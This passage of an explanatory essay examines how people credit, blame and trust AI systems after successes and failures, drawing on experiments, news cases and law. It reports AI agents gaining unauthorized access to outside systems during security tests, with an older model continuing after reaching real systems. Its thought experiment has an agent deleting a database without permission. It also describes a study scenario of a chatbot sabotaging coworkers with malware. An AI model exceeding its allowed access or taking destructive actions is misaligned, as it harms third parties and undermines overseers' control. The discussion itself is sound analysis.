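The experiments on drivers, AI offences and mock trials all involve harm. They show how blaming an AI can leave other people worse off, but they don't test whether success would have made people see the AI as more or less of an agent. Researchers could adapt the mock trial so that the AI's work on the shared server doubles sales for both businesses. Participants could divide the credit between the two owners, the deployer and the AI, then divide it again with the AI no longer an option. If the deployer took over most of the AI's credit but little of its blame, companies would have a reason to present their products as agents whether those products succeeded or failed.

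## Trust after an AI system succeeds or fails

Blame concerns the past, but people who work with an AI system must also decide whether to rely on it next time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty, from reliance, a choice about what to do. A clerk may distrust a program and still use it because the deadline is in an hour. Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is. People can rely on a system too little, as when someone rechecks every sum a calculator does, or too much, as when a lawyer files a chatbot's citations without reading them.

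### How much one more error should matter

Suppose that an AI system has read 20 invoices and got 18 right. Its user began with a uniform prior, which means treating every level of reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The user's estimate should now be

estimated reliability = (correct + 1) / (total + 2) = 19 / 22 ≈ 86%

The estimate falls to 19/23, or about 83%, if the system gets the next invoice wrong, and rises to 20/23, or about 87%, if it gets the invoice right. The error moves the estimate about six times as far as the success does, so reacting more strongly to failure than to success is not in itself a bias.

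The right reaction to an error also depends on the user's experience with the system. A new user whose first invoice comes back wrong should lower their estimate of the system's accuracy from 50% to 33%, while one who has already seen 180 correct answers in 200 should lower it by less than half a percentage point after another error.

A larger drop in trust needs a reason, such as evidence that the error is systematic. Suppose the misread invoice was in a foreign currency, and the user had thought there was a 10% chance that the system had a flaw in handling such invoices. With the flaw, it reads 10% of them correctly, and without it, 86%. One error raises the probability of the flaw from 10% to 42% and lowers the expected reliability on foreign-currency invoices from 78% to 54%. A second error lowers the expected reliability to 24%. The user then has good reason to stop using the system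 for foreign-currency invoices, but little reason to stop using it for the rest.

### Traits and glitches

Seeing an AI system as an agent could change how far a user generalises from one error. A person who misreads an invoice may be careless, and a careless person will probably make mistakes with contracts and calendars too. If the user thinks of the AI system in the same way, one error will lower their trust in everything it does. A user who calls the error a glitch will only lose trust in how the system read that invoice, which is also a mistake if it misreads every foreign invoice.

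Success can mislead people in a similar way. Someone who explains a tax rule clearly has usually studied tax law and can answer related questions, but a language model may explain the rule well and then fail to apply it. A user who takes the explanation as a sign of understanding will rely on the model for tasks they have never seen it do well.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from what a model gets right or wrong, across 79 tasks. People's generalisations were consistent and predictable, but the models' abilities did not always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

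People also seem to use themselves as a guide to AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to the average human choice than to its actual choices. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper, argues that users treat fluent output as evidence of understanding. Both papers fit the idea that seeing AI as an agent distorts people's reliance on it. But people might use human abilities as a guide because they know no better one, without believing that the model plans or chooses anything.

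### From one AI to all of them

A failure can also affect trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 people on government use of AI, for example to allocate benefits. People generalised an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more broadly than they did a human's failure to other humans.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether the same happens with immoral behaviour. In their first study, 720 people read about an unnamed assistant, either a chatbot or a human, with a deadline at work. In one version, the assistant follows standard procedure to download software. In the other, it deliberately downloads malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts its coworkers' work. The second study, with 684 people, named the assistant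 Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general instead of assistants.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the group was to do bad things, such as breaking the law against an authority's instructions. The researchers call this negative moral agency.

| Group rated | After a neutral act | After an immoral act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
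| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first study, the immoral act lowered opinions of both kinds of assistant, and the two drops did not differ significantly (p = .07). In the second, one AI's misconduct lowered opinions of AIs in general, while one human's misconduct did not significantly change opinions of humans. The same pattern appeared when participants rated how likely each group was to do good things and how much moral concern it deserved.

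Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it may be partly reasonable. Participants began with a much better opinion of AIs than of humans, and even after the AI's misconduct they thought AIs less likely than humans to behave badly (3.61 against 4.15). They have also known thousands of people and probably few AI systems, so one bad example should change their opinion of AIs more. The researchers also suggest that people lack the experience to form settled views of AI.

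It is unclear why the results differed between the two studies, because the researchers made three changes at once: they named the assistant, broadened the groups and asked every participant about both groups. They suggest that each change made the human assistant seem less typical of humans, but only separate experiments could show which changes mattered.

"Negative moral agency" is mostly a prediction of bad behaviour, so participants could expect more misconduct from AIs without thinking them any better at planning or choosing. The studies did not measure trust or reliance. They also do not show that the outcome itself had an effect, because the assistant behaved differently in the two versions.

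How far people should generalise from one AI system to others depends on what the systems have in common. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so an error by one copy is strong evidence about the others, whereas one clerk's mistake reveals little about another clerk. The model's error is weaker evidence about another company's model and almost no evidence about a chess program. A question about "AIs, in general" covers all of these systems, so researchers cannot use the answers to tell sensible generalisation from prejudice.

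### Why some people thought the robot cared

People can also reach different conclusions about the same machine because their own choices led to different results. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two experiments in which participants searched dangerous places in a simulation. A robot entered each place first and advised whether to wear protective gear. The experimenters scripted its correct and incorrect advice, so participants with the same version of the robot got different results only because they followed or ignored the advice at different moments.

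Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three traits in a standard model of trustworthiness. Those who had made more correct choices rated it as more benevolent, for instance agreeing more that it was "concerned about my welfare". After adjusting for the robot's version and how often people followed its advice, each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating 0.13 points higher on a 7-point scale in the first experiment (199 people) and 0.10 points higher in the second (159 people). Correct choices predicted integrity ratings only in the first experiment, and the evidence that they predicted ability ratings was weak.

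Gurney and colleagues suggest that participants' feelings about their own performance affected how they saw the robot. The figures also fit a narrower explanation, that participants may have resented a robot whose advice got them killed. In the second experiment, the estimated effects of choosing correctly and of following advice together imply that following a good recommendation made almost no difference to perceived benevolence, while following a bad one lowered it by about 0.22 points. Such resentment would still be poor calibration, since the advice was equally bad for those who ignored it, but it would not mean that people credit a robot for their own good choices.

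The experimenters did not assign anyone to do well or badly, so some other difference between participants could explain the correlation. A better test would randomly assign good or bad results. It should also include questions about planning and choice, because the benevolence questions don't measure agency directly. For example, people could agree that the robot "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me" either because they think it is kind or because they think it can't do anything knowingly.

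### Correcting the wrong decision

Failures are harder to learn from when several AI systems contributed to them and the result comes late. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers. DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft should protect the player's carrier, and OffenseAI recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes before they saw the final score.

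Players scored best when they sent their defending aircraft late and a few at a time. DefenseAI tended to recommend sending them immediately and together, so players needed to overrule it to score well. After a bad score, however, many kept the same defence and delayed their attack, although the timing of the attack mattered less. They did this much less often after a good score.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong part of the decision. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the players' moves. Players may just have felt safer with some aircraft in reserve, without blaming OffenseAI. The players rated their trust in each adviser after every game, which could help settle the question, but Parakh and Feigh do not analyse those ratings in the paper.

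The scores were also a misleading guide to the quality of the advice. The researchers used well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores tended to be higher. Players who based their trust on the score would therefore have trusted the worst advisers most.

### Algorithm aversion ten years on

The best-known claim about trust after failure comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). As summarised in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), people stop using fairly simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and penalise them more harshly than they do human advisers. Other researchers soon found the opposite in some cases, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called algorithm appreciation. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with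 Transparency* (2025) still lists low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes among the possible causes of aversion, but recent experiments with generative AI have produced more moderate results.

Anthis and colleagues showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. For someone who does not mind risk, the highest bid worth making is the reward multiplied by the chance of success. The table compares the average bids with those calculated using the rule from the invoice example.

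| Errors in ten attempts | Estimated reliability | Recommended bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 42 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 67% | 33 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 50% | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More errors reduced reliance, but by much less than they should have. Going from one error to five lowered the recommended bid by 17 cents and the average bid by only 6 cents. Participants bid too little for the best tool. They had to write the prompts themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's.

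The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to reduce trust more than failures on hard ones, as they would if people judged the tool by human standards. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not significant (p = .161). Participants' general expectations of AI did fall slightly more after easy failures (p = .036), so judging AI by human standards may affect what people think of it more than how they use it.

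In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in trivia tournaments where teams included AI systems. A team could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering by itself for the rest of the game. One AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

Teams usually reacted more slowly than this, muting an AI later than would have been best 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time. The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. Players could still see a muted AI's suggestions in the part of the game where the team conferred, so they could use its knowledge while distrusting its judgement about when to answer. This is better calibrated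 than trusting or distrusting the AI as a whole.

When teams conferred, they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI suggestion and let a wrong suggestion replace their own correct answer in 1.7% of cases. But when they had the wrong answer and one of their two AI teammates agreed with it, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

The two studies show that people don't generally abandon a modern AI system after a few errors, and often react to them too weakly or too late. Neither study included a human adviser who made the same mistakes, so they can't show whether people still penalise machines more harshly than they penalise humans.

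### Does perceived agency change reliance?

This would matter more for the question of agency if seeing a system as an agent made people rely on it. Earlier experiments suggested that it does. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes one in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features. De Visser and colleagues (2016) found that errors reduced people's trust less when the agent was humanlike, the opposite of what one would expect if people took each failure as a sign of bad character. But a name or a voice can also make a machine seem friendlier, more capable and more familiar, so these results do not isolate the effect of perceived agency.

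In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT on twenty mental capacities and to compare the populations of pairs of countries. Participants could change each answer after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT but was really an earlier participant's answer. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT, which included planning, choosing and reasoning, took the advice more often. Those who attributed more capacity for experience to it took the advice slightly less often.

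This is a correlation, and the intelligence ratings also covered knowledge and memory. Someone who thinks ChatGPT knows a lot about countries has a good reason to take its advice, whether or not they think it can choose. Participants who gave their ratings after the task attributed about as much intelligence to ChatGPT as those who gave them before. But participants weren't told which answers were wrong, so this doesn't show that errors leave perceived agency unchanged.

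To test whether perceived agency affects reliance, researchers have to change perceived agency and measure whether reliance changes too. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In their second study, 604 people either watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models. Participants then answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The companion group gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time, and the other groups did so 74% to 76% of the time, but the difference was not significant.

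The machine video had one effect, on the half of Theta's answers that contradicted themselves. People who had watched it accepted those answers less often than others did (57%, against 62% across all groups). Seeing the system as a machine with less agency is unlikely to have helped them notice the failures, because in the first study the video had not changed what mental capacities people attributed to language models.

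Chen and colleagues also found some sign of an effect in the other direction. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who had used Theta rated the cognitive capacities of language models lower than those who had not. They may have been reacting to Theta's contradictions, but no group used a reliable Theta for comparison. The effect was also not significant across all groups (p = .168).

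Making a chatbot more humanlike doesn't reliably increase trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of the same chatbot. The most humanlike version had a human name, varied its response speed and showed warmth. People found it more humanlike, but in a game with real incentives they didn't entrust more to it than to the least humanlike version. They also didn't think it was more intelligent or competent, which may be why they didn't trust it more.

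Few of the recent studies measured both agency and trust, and fewer still varied how well the AI performed.

| Study | Did it measure agency? | Did it measure trust or reliance? | Did researchers vary the AI's performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | Yes, within "intelligence" | Both | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, among other capacities | Both | Yes, from answer to answer |
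| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Only perceived intelligence | Both | No |
| Manoli and colleagues | No, only expected moral behaviour | No | They varied its conduct |
| Gurney and colleagues | No | Perceived trustworthiness | In one of the two experiments |
| Parakh and Feigh | No | Trust, but not analysed | Yes, along with difficulty |
| Anthis and colleagues | No | Reliance | Yes |
| Gor and colleagues | No | Reliance | No |

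A direct test could combine two of these designs. Participants would watch either the companion video or the machine video, see an AI tool succeed or fail at drawing diagrams, and then bid to use it for more diagrams and for an unrelated task such as translation. If people take an agent's failure as a sign of a lasting trait, a failed diagram should lower translation bids more among those who watched the companion video than among those who watched the machine video. If they take an agent's success as a sign of understanding, a successful diagram should also raise translation bids more in the companion group.

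## Credit and blame for AI in law and public debate

Participants in an experiment judge an AI system that a researcher has described to them. In public, companies, officials and journalists write the descriptions, and many of them have a stake in who gets the credit or blame.

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. A Parisian art collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the image. It kept all the money, sharing none with Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code it had apparently reused with few changes. Obvious told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art".

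*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the sale to test whether such descriptions affect how people divide credit and responsibility. In one study, some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, while others read about an AI artist that acted by itself. Those who read about the AI artist held the human artist less responsible, and held both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. They also gave the human artist a smaller share, and the technologist a larger one, when dividing $400,000 in proceeds or fines among the people involved.

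Some participants read that the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and others that it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Describing the AI as a tool or as an agent shifted responsibility in much the same way after either ending, with no significant interaction for the AI, the artist or the technologist. An artist who wants credit for success and less blame for failure would therefore do better to call the AI a tool after a sale and an agent after a fine. The opposite is true for a developer.

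Obvious did not act in its own interest in this sense, since it presented the AI as the creator of a work it was trying to sell. The claim may have reduced the credit the collective received, but it probably also raised the price. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two stories in the experiment differed in what the AI did as well as in how it was described, so wording alone might have a smaller effect.

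Another of their studies measured how humanlike people thought the AI was. Participants whose ratings were above the median gave the AI more responsibility than those below it (4.75 against 3.03), and humanlikeness and responsibility were more strongly correlated after the fine (r = 0.50) than after the sale (r = 0.21). The outcome also had a separate effect on responsibility (p < .0001). The signs of the reported statistics suggest that the AI got more responsibility for the sale than for the fine, which would match the results for the driving assistant. The article does not report whether the AI seemed more humanlike after the sale, so this is evidence about responsibility, not perceived agency.

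Speakers can also change how they describe AI when the outcome stays the same. A Christie's spokesperson said that contemporary artists had already adopted AI "as a tool", then said in the next sentence that an algorithm had "entirely" realised the artwork.

### Who discovered the enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction", but it also describes a new way of doing biology in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". Even the company's own account therefore does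 not present Claude as working entirely independently.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that scientists gave Claude one brief, to find new systems built around a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, opening new tasks as they went, and filed 19 reports for people to review. The discovery came from a side investigation, when an agent reading raw DNA noticed a repeating pattern. Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory tests. People thus set the goal and checked the results, while the agents decided how to search. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, told readers that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

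Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who has worked at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) adds that he had studied the system for four years and suspected that his work had contributed to the result. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific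 discovery on its own?* (2026).

Mestre's point about human guidance matters for agency because the more people steered the search, the less of the planning the agents did. His point about earlier work mostly concerns credit. A scientist who independently finds what a rival already knows has reasoned just as well, but can't claim to have been first. The earlier work would matter for agency only if it had reached the agents that ran the search.

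### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached the internet during security tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic first reported three such incidents and then found a fourth (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside systems. Claude is the one who acts in this sentence, as in the announcement about the enzyme. Calling Claude a tool would have suited Anthropic better, so developers don't always describe their systems in the way that suits them.

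Prokerala's *Anthropic discloses AI testing security lapse as Claude accessed real-world systems* (2026) reports that an outside partner had mistakenly left the internet connection on, although the instructions told Claude there was none. Claude believed that the real systems were part of the exercise and, according to Anthropic, did not deliberately escape. *Anthropic AI Breaches 3 Firms in Cyber Test* (2026), from the news agency ANI, summarises the company's position as operational failure rather than alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay in how people had set up the tests and not in the model's goals.

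This explanation attributes considerable mental capacity to Claude, including a false belief. Prokerala also reports that the newest model stopped once it recognised that it had reached real systems, while an older one continued. The false belief serves as an excuse, as it would for a person, because it makes the unauthorised access look unintentional. A company can therefore describe its system as an agent and still reduce the blame that falls on it, so counting words that imply agency would be a poor way to detect a double standard.

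Anthropic's two accounts may also differ because the events did. In both cases people set the task and Claude chose the steps, but the company treated the human part as minor in the discovery and as the main cause of the break-ins. Writing a research brief is a normal part of research, whereas leaving open a connection that everyone believed was closed is a mistake, and people usually explain an accident by looking for a mistake. Outside experts also put the emphasis on people, saying that organisations need better controls, as Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*.

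European officials have also focused on the companies. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This implies that AI could escape human control, but she addressed the demand to the firms that build it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales under the EU's AI Act. The incidents could count as a failure to assess risks, although the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers the incidents. Neither the companies' possible failure to assess risks nor the Act's coverage depends on whether an agent chose to leave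 its test.

### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 123 children. The US military was using Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and quotes retired general David Petraeus as saying he believes a human made the final decision. The two claims could both be true, but Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

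Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Of these cases, this comes closest to one speaker using agent language for a success and tool language for a failure. Anthropic had presented Claude as an autonomous discoverer, but after the strike its chief executive presented it as an aid to human decisions.

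Even so, Claude had different jobs in the two cases. The enzyme agents worked by themselves for most of a day, while in Maven Claude was one component of a system whose recommendations people were supposed to check. Someone applying a single standard could reasonably call Claude autonomous in the enzyme work but not in Maven. The statement about the strike also came months before the other one.

Palantir, the other developer, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). A company can deny that its product was defective without taking a view on whether the product makes decisions.

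Some journalists used much stronger language. Newsweek's headline describes AI as "betraying" the war effort, which implies that AI could have been loyal. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, blames AI in its headline, but the article lists outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, which is a mistake made by the people using the system. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* also names AI as the cause in its headline, while its summary describes excessive use of Maven as contributing to the strike.

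Headline writers need a short subject and an active verb whatever the outcome, so they make AI the subject of good news as well as bad, as in "Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system". Headlines that make AI the subject of terrible events therefore don't necessarily show that journalists are more likely to see an agent when things go wrong.

| Speaker | Interest | Outcome | Description of the AI |
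|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | Enzyme discovery | Agent: it "autonomously discovered" the system |
| Mestre | Researcher with earlier work | Enzyme discovery | Closer to a tool: people probably guided the search |
| Anthropic | Developer | Break-ins during tests | Agent, but a mistaken one in a faulty test |
| Amodei | Developer | School strike | Tool: a human makes the final decision |
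| Newsweek | Press | School strike | Agent: it "betrayed" the war |

These few cases cannot establish a pattern, because they were chosen for being famous, they differ in what the AI did, and anyone looking for a contradiction in a company's statements will probably find what seems to be one. A proper study would collect every announcement that a group of developers made over several years and record what people and the AI had each done. Raters who did not know the outcomes would then score how much choice each announcement gave the AI. The pattern would hold if developers described the AI as more independent after successes than after failures with the same amount of human involvement.

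### Inventors, authors and defendants

Courts in several countries have refused to recognise AI systems as inventors or authors, and they don't accept them as defendants either. Law is therefore a counterexample to any general claim that people see an AI system as an agent or a tool depending on whether it succeeds or fails.

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, brought the best-known cases over legal credit for AI. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court rejected the applications because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the judges read as a human being. They therefore did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of machines. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in *Thaler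 v Comptroller-General* (2023). In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another US appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright.

South Africa did grant a patent that names DABUS, in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention deserves one.

In both patent cases, the judges assumed that DABUS had produced the inventions by itself, and Thaler lost for that reason. The UK Supreme Court remarked that the result might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. Similarly, in the portrait experiment, describing the AI as an agent reduced the credit the artist received.

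An AI system cannot be a defendant, even if mock jurors assign it some of the fault. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger sued after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay.

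These rules treat the machine the same way after success and failure, but not the people who use it. Someone who leaves an invention entirely to an AI system can't patent it, but a company that leaves customer service to a chatbot must still pay for the chatbot's mistakes. This resembles the credit–blame asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe for users of generative AI. However, the judges in the patent cases based their decisions on their interpretation of statutes, not on how much effort Thaler had made.

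For the same reason, the rulings reveal little about how judges see machines. A judge might consider DABUS a brilliant inventor and still have to reject the application.

### Liability without a verdict on agency

Lawmakers can assign responsibility for harm without deciding whether an AI system is an agent, as the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

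Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and, for software that keeps learning, the effect of what it learns after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

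This directly answers the problem Matthias raised with his self-adjusting lift. Suppose a household robot teaches itself a shorter route through the kitchen and knocks boiling water over a child. Under the directive, the family's lawyers would argue that people are entitled to expect a kitchen robot not to learn dangerous routes. They would not have to show that the manufacturer foresaw this route or that the robot chose it. The manufacturer also could not avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if it came from software still under the manufacturer's control.

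The family would probably not understand how the robot works, which would make a defect hard to prove. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. In most cases it can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

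The outcome still matters a great deal, because nobody has a claim if the same robot takes the same route through an empty kitchen and breaks nothing. Luck can therefore decide whether the manufacturer pays, but it has no bearing on what kind of thing the robot is, because courts don't have to decide that.

The directive does not cover many of the failures people argue about. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. If an AI assistant deleted a shop's customer records, the shop would have to rely on its contract or on national law, as would the companies that the test agents broke into. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the court would ask whether the developer or the user took reasonable care against a foreseeable accident, and it could answer without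 deciding whether the assistant meant to delete anything.

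## Criteria of agency that do not depend on how things turn out

A court can decide who pays for a deleted database without deciding whether the software that deleted it was an agent, but an engineer deciding whether to run the software on another server needs to know more about what it was trying to do. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria of agency that could help the engineer. To pass the luck test, a criterion must classify a system the same way in any two cases that differ only by chance.

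Suppose a company's server is almost full, and an administrator tells a program built on a language model to free 50 gigabytes. Engineers call such programs software agents, but "the cleaner" is a more neutral name. The cleaner finds old log files, which it could compress slowly, and a 60-gigabyte customer database, which it could delete at once. It reads that the company backs up its data every night and that about nine in ten backups work. Then it deletes the database. In one version, the latest backup is corrupt and the data is permanently lost. In the other, the backup works and the company restores everything within an hour.

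A short script that always deletes the largest file on the disk would have deleted the same database, with the same consequences.

### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging systems by how people can best predict them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his instructions for what he called the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the system is a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if this method usefully predicts its behaviour, whether or not it "really" has beliefs. A rough formula for the criterion is

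S is an agent if V(goals) > V(design)

where V(goals) is how well an observer can predict S by treating it as rational, and V(design) is how well they can predict it, with the same effort, from how it works.

Nobody could predict what the cleaner will do from the billions of numbers inside its language model. Someone who assumes that it wants 50 gigabytes of free space can predict that it will look for large things to remove and stop when it has removed enough. Assuming that the script wants something doesn't improve predictions, because the rule "delete the largest file" already predicts its behavior perfectly. The cleaner therefore counts as an agent and the script doesn't. This is true whether or not the backup worked, since the backup had no effect on what either program did.

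Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, treating it as wanting the room to be at 65 degrees. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that the stance adds something when it shows what varied behaviours have in common and a purely mechanical account is unlikely to. An animal, for example, seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. The cleaner would meet this condition if it also emptied caches, compressed logs and moved archives when those were the best ways to free space.

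### Lists of capacities

Another approach is to list the capacities an agent must have. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require three. In the table, *f* is the rule that turns a system's current state *s* and an input *i* into its next state.

| Capacity | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | It responds to a stimulus by changing state | f(s, i) ≠ f(s, no input) for some i |
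| Autonomy | It can change state without a stimulus | f(s, no input) ≠ s for some s |
| Adaptability | It can change the rule by which it changes state | f later ≠ f now |

Whether a system has these capacities depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at. An administrator who watches the cleaner try one method, fail and switch to another sees it change its rule. An engineer who looks at the language model's internal numbers sees no change in them, so at that level the cleaner isn't adaptable. Whether the cleaner counts as an agent therefore depends on the level, but at either level the answer is the same for both endings. The script never changes its rule and is not an agent at either level.

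Floridi and Sanders treat morality separately from agency, as a threshold on the harm the observer measures. An agent is morally good if none of its actions exceeds the threshold, and evil if any does. They don't require the agent to have free will, mental states or responsibility.

Here the outcome can change the moral judgement, depending on what *m* measures. If *m* counts deletions without permission, the cleaner crosses a threshold of zero in both versions. If *m* counts customer records lost for good, the cleaner is evil when the backup is corrupt and good when the backup works. An observer who wants a judgement that doesn't depend on the outcome has to measure what the cleaner did rather than what happened to the data later.

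Critics have questioned both the criteria and what follows from them. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* finds difficulties with all three capacities. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between human moral agents and computers. It also asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Matthias raised a similar problem with his lift example.

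### Blameworthiness before the outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) calculates blameworthiness from what was likely before the agent acted. It starts by giving the agent an epistemic state, which consists of the causal models the agent considers possible, a probability for each model, and a utility for each possible result. It therefore assumes, rather than tests, that the system is an agent.

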